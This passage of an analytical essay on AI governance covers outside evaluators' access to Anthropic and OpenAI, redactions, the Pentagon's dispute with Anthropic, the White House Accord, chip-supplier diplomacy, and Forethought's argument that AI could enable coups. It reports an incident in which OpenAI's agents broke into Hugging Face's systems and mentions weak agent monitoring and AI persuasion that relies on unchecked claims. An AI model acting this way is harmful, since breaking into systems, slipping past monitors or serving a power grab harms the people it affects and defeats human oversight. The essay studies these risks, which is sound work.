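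| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can make narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly | Reports to follow; OpenAI can redact confidential information, and assessors can disclose that it made major redactions |

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. It plans three levels, and evaluators at the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at that level and is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once the review is finished. Anthropic has a fair reason to be cautious at first with organisations it doesn't know well. But an evaluator that hopes Anthropic will move it up a level has a reason to make its first review favourable.

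### How far OpenAI kept its promise

The four groups at OpenAI have narrower tasks than Altman's phrase "employee-like access" suggested. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce will review tests for deception and manipulation in a pilot lasting six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro, but will also publish its findings.

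Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's terms require its assessors to bring in OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who contacts them without the company's approval. A worried engineer would therefore have to identify herself to OpenAI before she could explain her concern to the assessors. Von Arx thinks evaluators need such conversations because employees "help you find your blind spots".

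OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups and the studies they had agreed to do, since nobody had forced OpenAI to invite the groups. But he concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented it as part of the White House Accord, a looser promise that Trump and leading AI companies signed in late September, without mentioning the commitment Altman had made earlier that month.

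His reading seems right on the evidence so far. The assessors have more access than outsiders had a year ago, but less than Altman promised. A six-week pilot is a reasonable way to begin a longer programme, but it also gives OpenAI a regular chance not to renew with an assessor it dislikes.

### What METR could and could not print

On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents about Anthropic that show how an evaluator behaves when a developer can redact its evidence. According to the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, they came from a study that was separate from the embedded programme and began before it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

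ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports McCandlish's defence of the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious argument, because a report that helped every developer speed up would increase the danger it described. The public cannot tell how many redactions it justifies, because the knowledge that would speed up Anthropic's rivals is largely the same information as its commercial secrets. METR could at least list the kinds of evidence that were missing, so readers know where they have to trust it.

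The companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it disagrees with the company in finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would probably not have published that finding, though it did the company little harm, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors may well welcome news that its models are improving twice as fast as before. A finding that would force Anthropic to delay a product would be a much stronger test of METR's independence.

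The pressure is clearer in an earlier investigation. In August METR and Redwood Research reported on the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they found gaps in the data they received. According to Reuters, they edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they disclosed. They also admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

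No contract clause removes the pressure on outside evaluators to keep their access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so. An evaluator that softens one report to be invited back may learn more in total than one that is never invited again, but readers of the softened report cannot know how much it left out.

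### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

Sacks went further and wrote that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Some of the links are real. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending donations to it, and Townhall points out that the fund directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's announcement of its first large funding round, in 2021, named Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as another investor. Schmidt Sciences also donates to METR.

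METR also has personal links to Anthropic. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Karnofsky was then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives and was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He has since joined Anthropic. METR has ties to Anthropic's competitors too. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

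METR says it is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It cannot take gifts from employees of the leading developers, or gifts made at their direction. But it uses a significant amount of free "tokens", the units in which companies charge for use of their models. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

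METR has so many donors that it could probably survive the loss of Tallinn's support. The ban on gifts from employees does not cover investors, who also profit from Anthropic's success. Under Anthropic's own test, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but the test would similarly miss a donor who holds shares.

The number of links does not prove bias, and some are almost unavoidable. Until recently, few people outside a small circle of researchers and donors worried about losing control of advanced AI, and that circle produced Anthropic, METR and much of the money for both. People from it may share assumptions about which dangers matter and whom to trust, which is what Kwak means by cultural capture. Comparing how METR treats different developers could reveal bias, but the companies' redactions make a strict comparison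 difficult. METR has published unwelcome findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI, including weaknesses in the systems each uses to monitor its own AI agents.

METR's need for access probably threatens its independence more than its donors do. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could buy tokens for any public model, but it can't buy six desks inside Anthropic. Anthropic also needs METR, because an assessment from an unknown or obliging evaluator persuades few people, and skilled evaluators are scarce. METR itself struggles to hire enough researchers, Barnes says, according to Business Standard. Anthropic's need gives METR some power to insist on its terms for as long as Anthropic wants the public to believe the result.

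## How does a state win over the companies and countries that could hold back its AI programme?

An AI developer decides how much its evaluators can see. A state that runs a secret programme can likewise decide how much its lawmakers and scientists see. The US government did this in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War and is the closest precedent for a state-run AI project.

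### The Manhattan Project's overseers

Officials at first paid for the atomic bomb out of general army funds, but by early 1944 they needed more money than they could hide. On 18 February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told the three most senior leaders of the House of Representatives about the project. George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science organiser, went with him. In June Stimson and Bush told four senators. These seven, out of 531 members of Congress, all agreed to get the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for.

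The leaders learned the secret and could feel that they had a part in the war effort's most important project. But they gave up the chance to question the spending in public, both for themselves and for 524 colleagues who didn't know there was anything to question. Stimson had a serious argument, since Germany might have been building a bomb too. The funding continued even after American investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one.

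A few members of Congress were harder to satisfy. Senator Harry Truman, who ran a committee on waste in war spending, dropped an inquiry into one of the project's sites in 1943 because Stimson asked him to. In 1945 Albert Engel, a Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, wanted an explanation before he would vote for more money. The War Department took him and four colleagues to see the uranium plants in Tennessee, and they raised no further objection.

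The scientists had more to withhold, because nobody else could build the bomb. In May 1945 Stimson set up a committee on atomic policy, with a scientific panel made up of Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer. The committee heard their views on the use of the bomb and on research after the war. On 16 June they reported that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", and added that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems. All four already held senior posts in the project before they joined the panel, so serving on it probably changed their minds very little. The panel was more useful to the government as a sign that it had consulted scientists, which is close to what Selznick called formal co-optation.

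Many scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory disagreed. The Franck Report, written in June by a group under the physicist James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Compton passed the report to Stimson's office with a covering note that criticised it. In July the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard the surrender terms and refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition until 1 August, and Truman, by then president, almost certainly never saw it.

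In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July, only 15 per cent favoured using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46 per cent, chose "a military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender. Compton could read that answer as support for an attack, and Szilard as support for a warning.

The dissenters gained nothing in 1945, but they had made no concessions that would keep them quiet later. Once the war ended and they could speak publicly, many lobbied against a War Department bill that would have given military officers a large role in atomic energy. Congress created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead.

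### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government paid for the Manhattan Project's factories and owned what they made, but it buys most of its AI from companies, which can attach conditions. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, and Google, OpenAI and xAI signed similar ones. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

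Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. He threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or to compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry. The threats were inconsistent, because together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to lose. Dario Amodei refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk label, which the department formally applied in March.

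OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours. The contract let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and barred it from having them direct autonomous weapons independently where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also kept control of its safety software and planned to involve its cleared engineers. After criticism, it added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

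OpenAI said its contract with the department protected the same limits Anthropic had asked for, but there was at least one important difference. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even if the law allowed the use, whereas OpenAI's published clause on weapons refers to the law and the department's own policy. OpenAI said the contract holds the department to those rules as they stood at the time, even if they later change. Outsiders can't check how firmly it does, because the full contract is not public.

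While this was happening, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI called it divide and rule in an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They wrote that the department was using each company's fear that the others would give in, and that this could work only while none of them knew where the others stood. The companies were again in a stag hunt. If all four had insisted on the two limits, the department would have had to accept them, go without the best models or use force. But xAI had already accepted the department's terms, so Anthropic could not count on the others. Altman asked the department to offer every company the terms OpenAI got, which would have removed the difference in treatment.

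Much of this is also ordinary procurement. A buyer who dislikes a seller's conditions can go elsewhere, and an army has good reason to avoid a supplier that might refuse a task during an operation. The supply chain risk label went further, because it also restricted what other companies could use in their work for the department. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found one of the two designations unlawful. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government.

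On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor who enforces its restrictions honestly and openly does not pose the kind of risk the law covers.

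The rulings leave two readings open, each concerning a different act. When the department replaced Anthropic with OpenAI, it bought what it wanted from a willing seller. When it blacklisted Anthropic, it imposed a penalty that other suppliers could see, and Lin found that it intended them to see it. Imposing such a penalty is one of the three methods Posner and colleagues describe for dividing a group. The department did not win Anthropic over. Anthropic kept its limits and lost the department's business, but the appeals court's ruling left it free to sell to the rest of the government.

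### The White House Accord

Four days after that ruling, Amodei was at the White House to sign an agreement with the president. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the other signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Elon Musk signed for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and the chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia (Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang) signed for their companies. On a single page, they promised four layers of checks at each company:

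1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, above all for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same things independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both.

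The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it contains no penalties, puts no agency in charge and does not specify who the auditors are or what they must test. The companies wrote only that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into law. In *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) quote Trump saying the companies were "going to be policing each other", but under the Accord each company checks itself with an auditor it chooses, and the companies meet only to agree on standards.

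The Accord benefited both the government and the companies. Some of the companies' leaders had spent September asking for slower development and federal rules. Trump ruled out federal regulation, but the Accord let the government show the public that it had acted. The companies got the president's endorsement of oversight they run themselves, and several already had the internal teams they promised. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary system in which the government would examine models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a move away from that approach.

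The Accord does not limit how fast anyone may build, so it leaves the concern about pace unanswered. That meets half of the definition of co-optation. The other half is that the executives have become less willing or able to press for restraint, and there is little sign of that yet. They also wrote that the controls were "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", which will make it awkward for them to oppose the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress with similar requirements. But lawmakers who want to vote against the bill can now say that the companies are already doing what it would require.

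On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that nothing published gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord. Clayton cited finance as a model, where regulators worked with the industry to develop ways to measure risk. Kwak's main example of cultural capture also comes from finance.

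Officials met the six companies again on 3 December, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and they agreed the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will check.

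Several people with an interest in stronger checks have noticed the gaps. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the arrangement and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited, but California also passed a law in October to vet auditors. The regular meetings also put the companies at legal risk, because private plaintiffs have already sued them under antitrust law for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

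### Countries that supply the chips

A government can threaten or reward a domestic company under its own laws. It has less power over foreign suppliers, and no country can yet build advanced AI chips without them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make nearly all the most advanced AI processors. Japanese companies supply other machines and chemicals, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processors. Replacing any of these suppliers would take years.

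A halt in Taiwan's chip production would hurt an AI project within months, as soon as stocks ran out. If the Netherlands refused to export new chipmaking machines, factories that already had them could continue for a while, but would eventually need ASML's parts and engineers. These suppliers also depend on the United States for components, design software, customers and military protection. ASML, for example, makes the light source for its best machines at its own factory in San Diego.

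So far the United States has mostly used its influence to make these countries withhold technology from China, and it has not had to overcome an ally's objection to American AI. That record is still the best guide to what it could offer or threaten if an ally did object.

American officials began pressing the Dutch in 2018 to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and the Dutch government let the export licence lapse in 2019. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chip-making equipment to China. Foreign rivals could take over those sales, so the policy would fail unless the Netherlands and Japan joined. The three governments reached an agreement in January 2023 and never published it. Japan began restricting 23 kinds of equipment in July, and the Dutch began restricting some of ASML's older machines in September.

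Either of the two allies could have defeated the policy, so each had the bargaining power of an overseer who can halt a project alone. Each also had a lot to lose. China bought more than a quarter of ASML's machines in 2023, and days after the Dutch published their rules, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

The foreign direct product rule gave the United States a strong threat, because under it the country claims control over goods made abroad with American technology. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the United States had warned allies it might apply the rule to ASML and to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker. When it extended the rule that December, it exempted countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. This let the two governments keep control of their companies' licences, as long as they used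 it much as Washington wanted.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | What the United States offered or threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The most advanced lithography machines | American controls on its companies' exports, with an exemption for matching them |
| Japan | Other chip-making machines, specialised chemicals | The same |
| South Korea | Fast memory chips | Permission for Samsung and SK Hynix to equip their factories in China, cut to yearly licences from 2026 |
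| Taiwan | Advanced AI processors | Lower tariffs, in return for $250 billion of investment in the United States |

The yearly licences for the Korean companies work like the monthly instalments Montesinos paid, because the recipient always risks losing the next one. The January 2026 agreement with Taiwan may weaken Taiwan's bargaining position for longer. Every advanced factory TSMC builds in Arizona makes the United States less dependent on Taiwan, so Taiwan has less to withhold.

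Newer agreements offer partners a place in the supply chain. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing that chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed at the start, and the Netherlands attended without signing. The partners can expect joint projects, investment and protection from shortages. But the declaration is not binding, and it gives partners no say over how American companies build or use AI.

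### Should a state press companies or their governments?

American officials could have pressured ASML directly instead of pressuring the Dutch government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) opens with that choice and uses a model to explain when each approach gets more from a given threat.

Suppose a small country has ten phone companies that use both American parts and a Chinese network system. The parts are worth 4 to each company. The system is worth 6 to each company if all ten use it, but only 3 to a company that uses it alone, because shared equipment improves with wider use. The United States tells each company to give up the system or lose the parts. A company that expects the other nine to comply will comply too, because the parts are worth more to it than a system it would use alone. Together, the ten companies give up a system worth 60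 to keep parts worth 40.

Their government would count the whole loss. Faced with the same threat, it would refuse, because it would lose 60 by complying and only 40 by refusing. But the United States can threaten a government with more. If it also threatens to cut off parts worth 50 to the country's carmakers, the government would lose 90 by refusing, so it gives in. Threatening the carmakers directly would have been useless, since they don't buy network equipment.

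In the model, a powerful state gains more from pressing companies when each company's choice strongly affects the others, and more from pressing the government when the state's best threats fall on industries it doesn't want to change. The more harm it sees in the rival's technology, the more it prefers to press the government. Clayton and colleagues concede that their model treats the small country's government as passive while the companies are under pressure. A real government could prepare, for example by paying companies to find other suppliers.

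ASML only partly fits this model. No other company makes machines that match its best, so the Americans had no rival supplier to play it off against. But the Dutch government could legally stop ASML's exports, and it had many other interests at stake in its relations with Washington. The model therefore helps to explain why so much of the bargaining took place between governments.

China can make offers and threats of its own, so a state competing with it has to offer more to win other countries over. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes two great powers that trade with each other while each tries to limit the other's influence elsewhere. A power pursuing containment sells less to its rival and demands that other countries buy less from that rival. *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks* (Meyer and Wesseler, 2025) measured such efforts during the Cold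 War and found that payments and threats both made countries comply, but at high cost. Countries that supply something irreplaceable can probably demand even more.

### Sharing the project

A state could also offer other countries part of the AI project itself. In one proposal for sharing the benefits, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2025 that investors all over the world, including governments, could own shares in the companies that build the most advanced AI. Foreign shareholders would gain if the project succeeded, provided they could trust it to pay them. They would also have the same reason as OpenAI's staff to dislike anything that delayed it. Such shares could win their holders' consent without giving them the power to refuse, because a small shareholder cannot stop a company from doing anything.

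Other proposals involve sharing control. Rose Hadshar, who studies concentrations of power at the research organisation Forethought, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that she was sceptical of a new Manhattan Project and worried about any international body that would centralise all AI development. She and the philosopher William MacAskill prefer something like Intelsat, the satellite consortium that governments founded in 1964. Member states would govern the body jointly, and it would hire several competing developers so that no single one could leave everyone else dependent on it.

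How much power the partners get depends on the voting rules. In Intelsat's early years, members' votes depended on how much they had invested, and an American company, Comsat, held about 61 per cent of the votes. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40 per cent.

Suppose the United States has 52 of 100 votes in an AI consortium, Japan 15, Britain 13, and the Netherlands and South Korea 10 each. If a simple majority can approve a training run, the United States decides alone and its partners only advise. If approval takes 67 votes, the United States needs 15 more. It can get them from Japan alone or from any two of the others, so a generous contract for one Japanese chemical company might be enough to win Japan's vote and approve the run. The Netherlands could block a run alone only if every member had to agree. The United States might well decline to join on those terms,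 since it could build the AI without a consortium.

Britain once had a veto over American use of the atomic bomb. When it merged its atomic work with the Manhattan Project under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain also let the American president decide its share of any industrial benefits after the war. In July 1945 British officials consented to the bomb's use against Japan with hardly any debate.

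Roosevelt had not told Congress about the agreement. In 1946 Congress passed an atomic energy law that cut Britain off from most American research. The following year two leading Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were horrified to learn that a foreign government could forbid the United States to use its own weapon. They would not support more aid to Britain, which badly needed the money, until the veto was removed. In January 1948 Britain gave it up, along with much of its share of the uranium from the Belgian Congo, in return for a limited exchange of information.

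## Would more capable AI make winning people over easier, or unnecessary?

Britain's veto over the atomic bomb lost most of its value once the United States could build bombs without British help. More capable AI could similarly reduce the power of employees, officials and soldiers, who can restrain a company or a government mainly because it needs their work.

### Governing without helpers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that more capable AI could make winning people over unnecessary. Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, which gives them some power whatever the constitution says. AI systems that outperform the best human experts, along with robots that do physical work, could replace them, and whoever controls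 the systems could build them to obey one person.

Davidson illustrated how rulers depend on other people's cooperation in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. After a military coup in Ghana, so many parts of society were dissatisfied that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government. They had the guns but could not run the country alone. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI might let such a regime replace the people who will not cooperate. He adds that a leader who needs many supporters must give them a justification they can believe in, which limits how openly he can grab power. A leader who relied on an AI workforce would not need to persuade it with such a justification.

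Hadshar expects that the usual checks could formally remain but stop having much effect. In the scenario she described to Qureshi, the United States still holds elections, but parties use biased AI systems to choose their candidates, and voters without jobs elect whoever offers the best state payments. A small group decides foreign policy and investment. Governments that depend on revenue from AI companies would also have less reason to care about citizens, as in some oil-rich autocracies. In Kenkel's terms, the ruler would no longer depend on what his subjects produce, so he would lose little by setting them against one another.

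OpenAI's staff were able to reverse the board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 because nobody else could build the company's models. If AI had been doing that work, their threat to leave would have been empty. That would have helped the directors and hurt Altman, provided the AI systems followed the board's orders. Automation shifts power from the people who do the work to whoever gives the orders, who might be a chief executive, a board or a ministry.

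The change would probably come in stages, and AI could make winning people over easier long before it makes it unnecessary. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, needs 1,000 engineers and AI takes over the work of 900. If AI cannot do the work of the other 100, they can still stop the project by leaving. Each has more bargaining power than before, but Larkfield has only 100 people to win over and can pay each of them ten times as much with the same budget.

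### What an AI workforce would still need

Chip suppliers, power utilities and governments can restrain a project by withholding things other than labour. An AI system may help design a better chip, but a factory still needs machines like ASML's to make it. A project that has replaced its staff with AI may depend more on these suppliers, because a power cut would stop its whole workforce. Hadshar accepts that a shortage of computing power would slow the growth of AI workforces, though she expects owners to turn money into labour much faster than they can today.

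Rival projects are another check. Forethought concedes that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had equally capable AI, because others could resist with the same tools. But it expects access to narrow as training costs rise, AI speeds up its own development and governments centralise the work. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on one difficult science benchmark. Even so, each of the three has reason to resist if another tries to dominate. Economic power was also still widely spread in 2025, when no country earned more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earned as much as 1 per cent (Hadshar 2025, *Extreme power concentration*).

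AI systems might also refuse orders. Forethought expects public pressure to make them follow the law, especially in government and the armed forces. But it worries that leaders would press for obedience instead, and that it is hard to specify what a system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal.

Hadshar thinks the strongest objection is that almost everyone would lose if a handful of people took control, including many of today's elites and the staff of trailing AI companies, so they should combine to prevent it. She replies that events may outpace institutions, that secret deals are hard to notice, and that wars or unemployment may distract people. High returns on investment could also make many wealthy people richer and less inclined to resist. These are plausible reasons for coordination to fail, and the overseers who each accepted a small courtesy show that a group can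 consent to its own loss even without such distractions. But none of this is evidence that coordination will fail. The argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published it, and Hadshar says she would not be very worried about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving.

### AI against trained persuaders

A project that cannot replace a regulator or a director might still use AI to persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations.

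In three of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The typical discussion lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. All but the ordinary online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. After the AI beat them, 43 of them returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

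| Human persuaders | Number | Points gained over the control group | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, those who made more claims changed more minds, but this correlation does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion.

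Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. In the earlier hospital example, the developer persuaded the official honestly because her staff could repeat the developer's tests. An official who is persuaded by 37 claims she has no time to check may have changed her mind without getting an answer to her objection.

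The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to the charity Save the Children. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. The AI's effect was over three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is more certain.

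Most of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants about the same policies five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. They also detected no difference in a new decision about donations after four and a half months.

### Would it work on an official?

The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers, with at most £1 at stake. A regulator, by contrast, can have her staff check the claims, ask a competing company about them and wait a week before deciding. She also has to defend her decision to a minister or a court, and she may trust a colleague of ten years more than a fluent stranger. But knowing the subject protected participants only modestly. The AI's lead over people was 7.0 points with participants who knew less about the policy and 5.4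 with those who knew more. None of them was responsible for the decision, so knowledge may make more of a difference among professionals.

A change of opinion also matters only if it changes the decision. An official whose rating of a project's safety rises from 20 to 33 out of 100 would still refuse a licence, but the same rise might lead an official who started at 45 to grant it. The effect of a conversation can fade, so it is more likely to change a director's vote an hour later than a regulator's decision after a six-month review.

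Companies could gain more from how much AI can write than from a single conversation with an official. A developer could answer every question at length, in every consultation, at almost no cost, and so cause what Wagner calls information capture. Its critics could use AI to reply, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that whoever builds the most persuasive systems could decide which positions those systems will argue for. An opponent of an AI company might have to rely on that company's product, unless a rival offered one as good.

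### Why a promise may lose its value

Offers face a different difficulty, because recipients have to believe the project will honor them. Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a promise is hard to believe because whoever made it will later gain by breaking it.

Suppose an allied state would lose 20 by giving up its power to block an AI project, and the project promises it 50 once the AI earns money. If p is the probability of payment, the state should accept only if

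50p ≥ 20,

which means that payment must be at least 40 per cent likely. At 25 per cent the promise is worth 12.5, and the state should refuse. The project could offer 100 instead, which would lower the threshold to 20 per cent, but a larger debt would give it more reason not to pay.

A project is less likely to keep its promises to its partners if AI will soon let it do without them. A developer that tells investors its AI will soon do most human work therefore also gives its partners a reason to doubt its promises. Forethought warns that the leader of an AI-enabled coup could later replace even his closest allies with AI. Anyone who believes this should be harder to win over with a promise today.

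In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) found the same mechanism behind models of coups, civil wars and wars between states. In each, two sides could share something valuable peacefully, but neither can commit to how it will be divided later. Either can use force to secure a share now, but doing so destroys part of the total. Powell showed that the two sides cannot avoid waste if what one side can secure for itself is expected to shift by more than the two would save by not fighting.

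Suppose Larkfield and a ministry are arguing over benefits worth 100. If the ministry orders a halt now, it is sure to get 55 and Larkfield 30, and the dispute destroys the other 15. If the ministry waits a year, Larkfield will have all its chips and a finished model, and will be sure to get 60. That would leave the ministry with at most 40, whatever Larkfield promises today, so it orders the halt. Both would prefer a deal that gave the ministry 60 and Larkfield 40, but a year later Larkfield could get more by breaking it. If Larkfield could be sure of only 40 by then, it would gain nothing by breaking the deal, so the ministry could believe the promise and would not need to order a halt.

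Large, rapid shifts in power are therefore dangerous for both sides. Powell was unsure how often they happen. He found the clearest evidence in legislatures, where a party can lose its majority in one election, and thought economic growth usually changes military power too slowly to explain wars. An AI project can produce some fast shifts without any great advance in AI, as when Larkfield receives its last chips. It is much less certain whether AI could change the balance of power between a company and its government as quickly.

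### Why a ruler might want a court that can remove him

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, approaches the problem from the supporters' side. His ruler needs captains to defeat challengers but is tempted to stop paying them once he has won. Myerson compares three arrangements:

1. The ruler deals with each captain separately. If he cheats one, only that captain deserts him, because the others do not find out.
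2. The captains meet at a court, where they learn how he treats the others. If he cheats one, all of them desert him when the next challenger arrives.
3. The court can also bring him down immediately.

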